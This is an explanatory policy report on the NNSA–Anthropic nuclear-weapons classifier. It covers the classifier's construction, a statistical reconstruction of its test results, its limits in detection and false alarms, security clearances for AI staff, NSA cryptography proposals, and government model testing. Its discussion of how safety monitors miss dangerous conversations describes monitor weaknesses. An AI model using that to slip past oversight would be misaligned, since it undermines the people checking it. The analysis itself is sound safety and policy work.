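### The new cloud for nuclear secrets

On June 30, 2026, between Lin's two rulings, NNSA announced its Secret/Restricted Data cloud with Amazon Web Services. The cloud connects the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites and gives weapons designers and manufacturers shared tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also run NNSA's first Genesis Mission projects, so the agency evidently expects to use AI there.

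The announcement does not mention Anthropic or testing AI models for dangerous knowledge, and it does not name any model that will run in the cloud. NNSA could conceivably use the cloud for red-teaming, since experts at several sites could question the same copy of a model, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

The new cloud is authorized for Restricted Data, but only at the Secret level, whereas NNSA tested Claude in a Top Secret environment in 2024. Anthropic and Axios gave that environment's level but didn't say whether it was authorized for Restricted Data. It is therefore unclear whether NNSA's staff could include Restricted Data in their questions to Claude or had to test it for nuclear secrets without mentioning any.

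## The US nuclear agency and Anthropic: a filter built from a list that could be shared

NNSA experts spent a year questioning Claude in a classified environment, but they could not share any classified findings with Anthropic. The company needed some of their knowledge to build a filter, so NNSA wrote an unclassified list of risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation may concern weapons development. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced on August 21, 2025.

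### How the two sides built it

Anthropic described a process with five steps:

1. NNSA wrote the risk indicators, drawing on its red-teaming. It chose them to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
3. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
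4. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores agreed with the expected labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

Marina Favaro, who oversees Anthropic's national security policy, called the list "controlled but not classified" in WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?* (2025). She probably meant controlled unclassified information, which the government can give to approved recipients without publishing it. Favaro considered this status crucial because it meant that Anthropic's technical staff and other companies could use the list. If NNSA had classified it, every engineer who read it would have needed a clearance, and Anthropic might not have been able to run the filter on its ordinary servers.

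A list based on secret knowledge can be unclassified because a warning sign can be less specific than the secret fact behind it. For example, a company that makes safes could ask hardware shops to watch for customers who want to know where to drill a certain model. The shops could act on the warning without learning the right spot, although they would learn that the spot matters. A list of nuclear indicators can similarly reveal some information.

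The same vagueness limits the filter's accuracy. An indicator that is too general will also match a student's coursework, but one specific enough to exclude the coursework may reveal too much about what is classified. NNSA may well know of more precise indicators that it had to make vaguer or leave out. If so, the filter is less accurate than one the agency's own staff could build for use inside a classified network.

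Anthropic has said little about the second step. It could have used the list like one of its constitutions, with an AI model writing training conversations for each indicator. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing. Anthropic's announcement does not specify the type of classifier, its threshold, or whether it checks Claude's answers as well as the user's questions. The announcement says the classifier monitors conversations and does not say that it cuts them off.

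### What each side kept to itself

Synthetic prompts allowed the two sides to work together without exchanging classified information or users' conversations.

| Material | Who had it first | Did the other side receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classified nuclear information | NNSA | No |
| Risk indicators | NNSA | Yes, as controlled information |
| Example prompts | NNSA | Yes |
| NNSA's verdicts and comments | NNSA | Yes |
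| Synthetic prompts and the filter's results on them | Anthropic | Yes |
| Users' conversations | Anthropic | No |

Anthropic probably learned the most from the list and the example prompts. When NNSA agreed with the expected label, its verdict added little, because Anthropic had already worked out that label itself. Anthropic would have learned more from a correction, which would have shown that it had drawn the line in the wrong place. It has not said how often NNSA corrected it.

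Keeping users' conversations private also meant that the nuclear experts checked the filter only on invented prompts. When it later began flagging real conversations, Anthropic's own staff had to decide which flags were right without the classified knowledge that makes NNSA's judgment valuable.

### What the test results mean

In testing that Anthropic called preliminary, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its decisions were correct. Axios first reported the remaining 5.2% as benign conversations wrongly flagged as harmful, then corrected this to harmful conversations that the classifier had missed.

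The three percentages are enough to work out the make-up of the test. Since the filter raised no false alarms, all of its errors were missed detections. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

1 − 0.962 = *p* × (1 − 0.948), so *p* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 73%.

Because Anthropic rounded its figures, the true share of concerning prompts could be from 71% to 75%. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign.

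Prompts come in whole numbers, which narrows this down further. If the total was between 301 and 337, only 12 missed detections can produce both of Anthropic's percentages, and the total must then have been between 312 and 320. A typical set of counts that fits is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Total | 219 | 97 | 316 |

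This reconstruction assumes that the published percentages come from a single test on all of the prompts.

The announcement's headline accuracy of 96.2% depends on this mixture. With the same detection and false positive rates, the filter would have scored 97.4% on a test split evenly between concerning and benign prompts, and close to 100% on ordinary traffic, where almost everything is benign. The detection rate doesn't depend on the mixture, but with 12 misses in 231 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%.

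The finding of zero false positives is the least certain of the three results because it comes from only 80 or 90 prompts. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in 85 benign prompts is (1 − *f*)⁸⁵. At *f* = 3.5%, that chance is about one in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore cannot rule out a false positive rate of around 3.5%, or nearly 4% if there were slightly fewer benign prompts.

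Even that range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial. Anthropic generated the hundreds of prompts from a smaller number of examples, and a filter that handles one prompt correctly will probably do the same for a close variant. Suppose the 85 benign prompts were five variants each of 17 examples, and the filter always treated variants alike. The test would then amount to 17 trials, and the true false positive rate could be as high as 16%.

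Anthropic also did not say whether it set aside fresh prompts for the last round. If that round included prompts it had already used to correct the filter, the results are too favorable.

### Why most flags would be false

Anthropic took the zero false positives as a sign that the filter would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But real misuse is so rare that a false positive rate too low to show up in 85 prompts could still mean that most flagged conversations are legitimate.

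Suppose that Claude's users have a million conversations on nuclear subjects, and that 100 of them are truly concerning. Both numbers are invented. At a detection rate of 94.8%, the filter catches about 95 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on the true false positive rate:

| True false positive rate | Real catches | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0 | 100% |
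| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.5% | 95 | 35,000 | 0.3% |

The published test is compatible with every row. At 3.5%, reviewers would read about 370 harmless conversations for each concerning one.

In this example, the false positive rate has to be about 0.01% or lower for even half of the flags to be correct. To demonstrate such a rate with synthetic prompts, Anthropic would need to run the classifier on roughly 30,000 benign ones without a false positive, and that is far too many prompts for government experts to check by hand.

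The filter's false positive rate is easier to estimate from live traffic. Nearly all conversations are benign, so nearly all flags are false alarms, and the share of conversations flagged is a good upper estimate of the rate. Anthropic can calculate this share without NNSA's help. It has published the equivalent figure for its constitutional classifiers but did not include one in its announcement of the nuclear filter. The figure for all of Claude's traffic would probably be much lower than the rate on nuclear subjects, because the filter is unlikely to flag a request for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula.

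### The filter on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the filter on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The company found that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones, and that many fell into gray areas that its test prompts had not covered. It still judged that the filter worked well.

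When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the filter wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic cleared them with hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A single question about a country's weapons program can be hard to interpret alone, but the additional context showed that the users were discussing current events.

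A second step like this can make a filter with many false alarms usable, though it lowers the detection rate somewhat. In the example above, in the row with a 1% false positive rate, if the second step cleared 99% of the false alarms but also wrongly cleared 10% of the real catches, about 100 false alarms and 85 real catches would remain. Nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct, up from fewer than one in a hundred, while the overall detection rate would fall from 95% to 85%. Anthropic has not published either clearance rate for its own system, so the effect of the summaries on detection is unknown.

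The evidence that the filter catches dangerous conversations in practice comes from Anthropic's red team. Some members were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the nuclear filter was on, and it flagged their prompts. This was in one respect a fairer test than the synthetic one, because the testers were not writing with this filter in mind. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were or whether the filter missed any. Professional testers also may not write like someone hiding a weapons project.

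Missed detections are generally much harder to measure on live traffic than false alarms. A false alarm reaches a reviewer who can recognize it, but nobody is likely to read a dangerous conversation that the filter scores as benign, because it is mixed in with millions of harmless ones. Prompts from in-house testers help because the company knows in advance that the filter should flag them. A published count of how many the filter caught and missed would have given a rough detection rate for the live system.

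### Whether the testing could show what to look for

The error rates measure how often the filter disagreed with NNSA's labels. They cannot show whether the list behind those labels was good, or whether Claude had any dangerous nuclear knowledge to protect.

Heidy Khlaaf raised both doubts in the WIRED article. She has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude would not help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theater. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the filter to protect.

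Khlaaf also argued that the testing that came first could be inconclusive. If NNSA's experts questioned Claude and got no dangerous answers, they might have asked all the right questions and found the model safe. But they could have gotten the same result with poor questions if the model had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material. The harmless answers are therefore weak evidence that the questions were comprehensive. She considered such a result, together with common nuclear knowledge, an inadequate basis for a list of risk indicators.

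This is a strong objection to treating reassuring test results as proof of good testing. But NNSA has not published its results, so Khlaaf had to assume that the model lacked the relevant data. Her objection to the list depends on where the indicators came from. A weapons designer knows which questions are worrying without seeing Claude's answers. If NNSA's staff wrote the indicators mainly from their own expertise, the list could be good even if Claude knew nothing. If they mainly wrote down what had produced alarming answers from Claude, the list would have gaps if the model knew little. Anthropic says only that the red-teaming informed the list, which is consistent with either account.

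A filter may also be useful for a model that contains no nuclear secrets. Someone who asks Claude for help with a nuclear weapon is worth noticing even if the help would be worthless, and Anthropic can close the account or alert the authorities. Monitoring users is a more modest purpose than preventing the model from leaking nuclear secrets.

Anthropic told WIRED that much of its safety work is building protections in advance against risks that future models may pose, and that the classifier was an example. This reply addresses the criticism that the filter is pointless now, but not whether the list is complete. Khlaaf saw no scientific support for the assumption that nuclear abilities would emerge in Anthropic's models without further training on the subject.

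Anthropic and Khlaaf may have in mind different kinds of knowledge that a weapons program needs. Anthropic's precaution makes most sense for physics and engineering that a sufficiently capable model could work out from published principles, and models have become much better at such reasoning since 2025. Khlaaf's skepticism makes most sense for measurements and practical experience that exist only in classified records, since better reasoning is a poor substitute for those.

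### Which danger the filter is meant to prevent

Oliver Stephenson, an AI expert at the Federation of American Scientists, took the risk more seriously than Khlaaf did. He told WIRED that the concerns deserved attention, although he did not find current models very worrying in most cases. He wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail who it thought might misuse Claude, for what, and how the model's help would make a difference. He also cautioned that classification requires the public to put a lot of trust in the officials who decide what is secret.

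News coverage of the announcement supports his point. Axios described a spy probing Claude for secrets about weapons development. FedScoop described AI systems that discover new chemical compounds and might incidentally produce information that makes a nuclear weapon easier to design. Extracting information the model already contains is a different danger from discovering something new to everyone, so the two call for different tests and probably different indicators. Anthropic's announcement refers broadly to "dangerous technical knowledge", which could cover both.

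The attacker's resources matter as well. A government that already has nuclear material and trained engineers might want help with a few hard technical problems. A small group would have neither, and its main obstacle would be getting the material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined, held workshops on nuclear security in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reports that attackers struggle mainly to get suitable nuclear material, and that a lack of dangerous knowledge holds them back less. If that is right, guards and locks maintain a small group's main obstacle, and a filter that blocks weapons knowledge maintains a lesser one.

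### Whether other companies adopted it

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for any AI developer building similar safeguards with NNSA, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the filter. The list's legal status allowed it to be shared with them in principle, although each company would presumably have to be approved to receive it and agree to protect it.

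No other company appears to have announced that it uses the list. The Forum's update of January 30, 2026, five months after Anthropic's offer, mentions classifiers that "flag keywords" as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work. The other options it gives are removing certain information from models and limiting how much sensitive information is public. It does not report that any member has adopted the nuclear filter.

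The Frontier Model Forum had chosen to study a different problem. Its experts warned at the outset that progress on nuclear risks is difficult without extensive expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum concluded that companies could avoid this difficulty by concentrating on earlier stages, namely the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian nuclear facilities. It dealt with the secrecy of weapons information by leaving out weapons design, while NNSA and Anthropic had written a list that officials could share.

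The Forum's new subject also involves secrecy, because details of how particular facilities are protected are often sensitive or classified. The update calls this a significant barrier for AI developers, who need realistic information about threats to design tests and decide how much risk is too much. It proposes that nuclear security experts describe credible threats to the companies without revealing sensitive details, which is close to what NNSA did for Anthropic.

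A list of indicators would probably work less well for protecting facilities. The Forum's experts were concerned that AI could combine scattered public information about a site, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive its staff. Little of this involves specifically nuclear knowledge. According to the update, inherently harmful knowledge is easier to identify in biology and chemistry, while attacks on nuclear sites resemble attacks on other critical infrastructure. A filter for nuclear topics could miss a request for a deceptive email that never mentioned the plant.

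Other companies may be using the list without saying so. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the web page for its nuclear program, says that publications in this field can create information hazards and that the Forum releases material only after careful expert review. A company might also prefer not to reveal which nuclear filter it uses. But the fact that it has one is not very sensitive, as Anthropic showed by announcing its own, and companies usually like to publicize their safety measures. The lack of similar announcements is therefore some evidence that the list has not spread far.

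### Whether it still runs in 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration put NNSA's help with the filter in doubt in early 2026, although Anthropic runs the filter itself. Salem mentioned the tool among the agency's dealings with the company. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether that help has continued or whether the dispute affected Anthropic's permission to use the list.

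Anthropic was still watching for nuclear misuse in July 2026, when it advertised for an analyst to specialize in radiological and nuclear harms. The job was one of 32 openings meant to prevent harmful use of its AI, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). The advertisement, Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), describes someone who reads real conversations and quickly decides whether each is benign research or a credible attempt at harm. The analyst also runs the monitoring process for nuclear topics and works with engineers to improve the models that detect violations.

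The advertisement does not name the classifier built with NNSA, so Anthropic could have replaced it with a newer one. Anthropic evidently had monitoring and detection models for this subject, and they probably included the 2025 filter or a successor. The job, which pays $245,000 to $285,000, also shows that people make the final decision. Analysts like this one review any false alarms that survive the automated steps.

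There is no public record of what the monitoring has caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, presents cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse but not nuclear weapons. The report does not show whether Anthropic found no serious attempts, found some and reported them only to the authorities, or had a filter that missed them.

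The qualifications listed in the advertisement include a degree or experience in physics or a nuclear field, and preferably knowledge of NNSA's guidelines, but not a security clearance. The person who decides whether a real conversation is dangerous may therefore know no more about the government's nuclear secrets than NNSA could put on its list.

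## Security clearances for AI company staff

The government could tell Anthropic's nuclear analyst more if that person held a security clearance. Engineers at American defense contractors have held clearances for decades so they can learn the secrets they need to build what the government orders. Some AI companies also have cleared staff. But a clearance doesn't authorize an employee to use classified information in a filter for public conversations.

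### How a private employee gets access

The government must approve a company before any of its employees can see classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets most defense contractors, defines this "facility clearance" as an administrative determination that a company is eligible for access (DCSA, 2023). Despite its name, the clearance covers the company, which needs a separate approval to store classified material on its own premises.

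Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for this clearance itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the access must meet a legitimate government need. An AI company that wants to build a better filter therefore needs an agency that has a use for it. The company must be based in the United States, and its foreign ownership, control or influence must not exceed what the government will accept. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats must all qualify for clearances. An agency can also request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined project if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk.

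The company then nominates employees who need access. Investigators look into each person's record, finances and foreign ties, and an official decides whether to grant the clearance. Like a government official, the employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know.

The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear information, called Q and L. A Q clearance can give access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret, while an L clearance gives access to Restricted Data only at the Confidential level. An engineer who wanted to discuss weapons design with NNSA's experts would probably need a Q.

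The standard nondisclosure agreement binds the signer for life unless the government grants a written release. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an official before disclosing it. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement to submit relevant writing for government review before they publish it.

### Waiting times

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported these average waiting times in 2026 for employees of defense contractors seeking their first clearance:

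| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The government's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives much shorter averages for early 2026, 44 days for Secret cases and 57 for Top Secret, but these cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If the 57-day and 97-day averages described the same group of Top Secret applicants, the slowest tenth would have waited an average of (97 − 0.9 × 57) ÷ 0.1, or about 457 days, for the investigation alone. The two averages come from different periods and probably different groups, so this is only a rough indication of how much the slow cases raise the average.

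Records of clearance processing times may be unreliable. GAO, the congressional watchdog, cites a 2023 review in which an inspector general found that several intelligence organizations had recorded or reported their processing times inaccurately. The Energy Department publishes separate figures for its own clearances.

A company without a facility clearance faces a further wait of unknown length. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 company applications a year, returns 67% of them as incomplete, and does not publish a processing time.

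The 243-day wait for a Top Secret clearance is about as long as the time between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company can avoid some of the delay by hiring people who already hold clearances, but it has to compete with the defense industry for them.

### OpenAI's cleared staff at the Pentagon

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government's staff, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

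OpenAI also runs and updates the safety classifiers that check how the Pentagon uses its models, which it provides only through the cloud. Under Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon, Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the risk scores. OpenAI said its terms were stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract, but it was comparing its own agreement with a competitor's.

Unlike the nuclear filter, these classifiers enforce OpenAI's bans on mass domestic surveillance, on directing autonomous weapons and on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI needs cleared staff because the Pentagon's use of the models is secret, and it does not mention learning weapons secrets from the government. The agreement is evidence that a company can keep its own staff and filters inside a classified network, but it provides little evidence of whether those staff could improve a filter for the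 public.

OpenAI expects its researchers to help improve the systems over time. They could do so directly inside the classified network, but bringing the improvements back to ChatGPT would be harder because a classifier retrained on secret prompts might itself count as classified. OpenAI has not said whether it plans to try this, how many cleared staff it has, or whether they can read the Pentagon's prompts.

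In a March 2 update, OpenAI wrote that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. A cleared OpenAI engineer working under the February agreement would therefore have no evident need to know the NSA's secrets.

### What a cleared engineer can bring back

Suppose an engineer maintains a filter that treats a certain manufacturing topic as harmless. After the engineer gets a clearance, a government weapons expert explains in a secure room that questions on this topic become worrying when they include a particular detail, and why. The engineer now knows about a gap in the filter that nobody at the company could have found without help.

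On the office's ordinary network, the engineer is not allowed to write the expert's reason into the filter's rules. Even if the engineer leaves out the reason, generating training conversations that combine the topic with the detail and labeling them concerning would reveal the connection. Merely asking an uncleared colleague to take another look at the topic would pass on part of what the expert said.

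A cleared engineer can ask the agency to release something. An authorized official might approve a warning sign that mentions the topic but not the detail, or might refuse. The company can use the material only if the official approves it, and then uncleared engineers can use it too, as Anthropic's staff did with NNSA's list.

Clearing an engineer could still lead to a better warning sign. An official who has never trained a filter may choose wording that is safe to release but also matches a lot of ordinary engineering coursework. A cleared engineer can point this out while discussing the secret version with the official, and the two can look for wording that protects the secret and still works. Without a cleared engineer, the official may learn of the problem only after the company has built and tested the filter.

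Cleared staff could also make better use of classified test results. Suppose government experts get a dangerous answer past a filter. A cleared engineer who reads the whole exchange may see that the filter can detect the topic but failed to do so in a long conversation. The company can probably reproduce and fix that software fault with unrelated examples. If the filter missed the topic altogether, the engineer still needs a release decision. An uncleared engineer who is told only that the filter failed cannot tell which problem to work on.

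A clearance also restricts an engineer in some ways. An uncleared colleague might find a worrying connection in published papers and add it to the classifier's rules. If the colleague asks whether the idea is right, an engineer who knows of the connection from classified material is not allowed to answer. The engineer may also have trouble showing that their own later ideas came from public sources. A company therefore has some reason to leave a few of its rule writers uncleared.

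### The NSA's proposal for cryptography research

In December 2026, clearances became an issue for knowledge that AI companies had discovered themselves. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that is designed to resist quantum computers and does not share these weaknesses.

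Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported the next day that the NSA, the government's main code-breaking agency, was considering new rules for such research. Geo News carried the report as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see significant findings first. The agency was also considering steps to stop commercial users from finding weaknesses in encryption with AI.

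The NSA had shown AI companies the proposals, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for sensitive work it orders, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters judged that a clearance requirement would be the strictest US limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

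Reuters' sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused this research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request but wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The two companies' joint statement did not mention a pause or clearances.

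Anthropic needed NNSA's help with the nuclear filter because NNSA had the secrets. In cryptography, the companies made the discoveries themselves, and the NSA wants to see them first. A clearance would let a company's mathematicians continue work they had begun without one. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

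The NSA might have trouble classifying that work under existing law. Cryptography has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and the executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned. A proof found by a company's model on the company's own computers does not obviously qualify, and sending the government a copy would probably not change that. The agency may therefore need the companies' agreement or a new legal basis.

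Classifying findings about weaknesses in encryption could also make it harder to build a filter for the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The companies' own researchers know the weaknesses, so they can judge what the safeguards should catch. If the government classified the findings, only cleared staff could work from them, and the companies would have the same problem with cryptography that they have with nuclear weapons.

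### Whether secrecy would help

Two days before the Reuters report, the MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), which argued against slowing this research. She welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and thought companies should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully. But she argued that people can trust encryption because researchers have openly tried to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

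Her argument also applies to the clearance proposal, although she was not responding to it. A clearance requirement would restrict who may look for weaknesses as well as who may hear about them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the research that Americans could not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

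Goldwasser's argument is much weaker when applied to nuclear weapons. When researchers find a flaw in encryption, its users can switch to stronger encryption, so the discovery helps defenders. Publishing a weapon design gives defenders no similar remedy. Mathematical results are also easier to rediscover, since a foreign company needs only computers and a capable model, while some nuclear knowledge comes from tests and facilities that few countries have.

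### Costs for the companies

Many AI researchers are ineligible for an ordinary clearance because they are not US citizens. In rare cases the government gives non-citizens a limited authorization, but it does not cover Top Secret information or Restricted Data. According to Geo News, if the NSA's rules took effect, companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or reserve key research for Americans. A company with a cleared nuclear team would face the same choice, and the engineer who best understands its filters might be ineligible.

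The cleared group would therefore probably be small, and its members would be hard to replace. An engineer who left could not put the classified reasons for a decision into ordinary handover notes, and a successor might wait eight months to learn them.

Secrecy would also limit what the company could publish. Anthropic has published its constitution for chemical weapons and detailed error rates for its constitutional classifiers, so outsiders can look for mistakes. Engineers who had learned classified reasons for a filter's design would have to keep those reasons out of any similar paper. Federal regulations also forbid a company to use its facility clearance in advertising. It may still advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, and those advertisements are one of the few ways outsiders can learn that an AI company does classified work.

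The company's access lasts only as long as the government allows. The responsible agency can end a facility clearance when the company no longer needs classified information, or revoke it if the company fails to protect the information it holds. The company must then return the classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A political dispute can have a similar effect by ending the work that justified the access, much as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon interrupted its work with NNSA.

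In the WIRED article on the nuclear filter, Heidy Khlaaf questioned whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to highly sensitive national security data. Her concern applies more to clearances, which exist to give people access to classified information, than to NNSA's list, which contained none.

Private companies have long handled nuclear secrets, and contractors run most of the laboratories that design American weapons. The government regulates how they protect classified information, and employees who leak it can go to prison. The products AI companies sell are less regulated than cleared contractors' handling of secrets.

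But a secret is at greater risk at an AI company than at most contractors. The company collects text to train models for the public, and a secret that got into the training data could be hard to find and remove. The clearance rules forbid this, but they depend on employees keeping classified and unclassified systems separate. Anthropic's biology filters were off for its contractors' exchanges for eleven months, so such lapses can last even at a company that takes safeguards seriously.

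## Tests that the government writes and keeps: the CAISI agreements and the 2026 executive order

A government can test a company's model without revealing any secrets to the company if the company hands over the model. Officials write the questions and marking rules, keep both from the company, and run the model themselves. NNSA's red-teaming of Claude worked in much the same way, but its experts could choose each question after reading the previous answer. A government-held test set stays the same, so officials can use it on several companies' models, or on one company's models a year apart, and compare the scores.

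According to UK AISI, a common technique is to ask a model hundreds of questions and have software score the answers. The developer often supplies a version with reduced safeguards, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Keeping the questions secret also makes the scores more trustworthy, because published questions tend to end up in training data, and a model can then score well by repeating memorized answers.

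Officials can keep their questions out of the company's logs by running a copy of the model on government machines, but then the company has to trust the government with its most valuable product. Secure enclaves, which hide their contents from the machine's operator, are meant to protect both the questions and the model.

### CAISI's agreements with AI companies

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, during the Biden administration, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include other leading developers. In late 2024, however, the institute and its British counterpart published some results from joint tests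 of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) describes them as renegotiated versions of Biden-era deals. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that CAISI evaluates models before and after release, and that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not break that number down by company or subject, so it is unclear how many concerned weapons.

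CAISI is part of a standards agency, and most of the government's weapons experts work elsewhere, so it convenes an interagency group of experts called the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). When NIST announced the group in November 2024, it listed members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the group. An official who knows a secret could therefore help write or mark a test without the secret leaving the government. The May 2026 announcement does not say whether nuclear weapons experts have taken part in any of the tests.

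The new agreements also allow for classified work. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* slightly overstated this by reporting that CAISI would test the models in classified environments; NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing. CAISI's usual work is unclassified. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says that it leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not among the examples, so a test based on Restricted Data would probably fall to another agency. The center was renamed because President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate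 US AI Policy* (2026).

The public soon learned less about these tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department took a description of the three agreements off its website in May without explanation, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave that instruction. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and another White House official to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify the blocked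 reports, the removed documents and the departure of two CAISI leaders.

The center still published some work after the instruction. NIST's list of the center's work includes later assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint test with UK AISI of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The recent reports on particular models all concern Chinese ones. The American companies that signed agreements presumably still receive results, but outsiders can't see the tests or the scores.

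### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the executive order on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals mostly with protecting government computers, but Section 3 covers testing AI models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Pentagon) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, acting for Homeland Security) 60 days to set up two things.

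The first is a "classified benchmarking process" to assess AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

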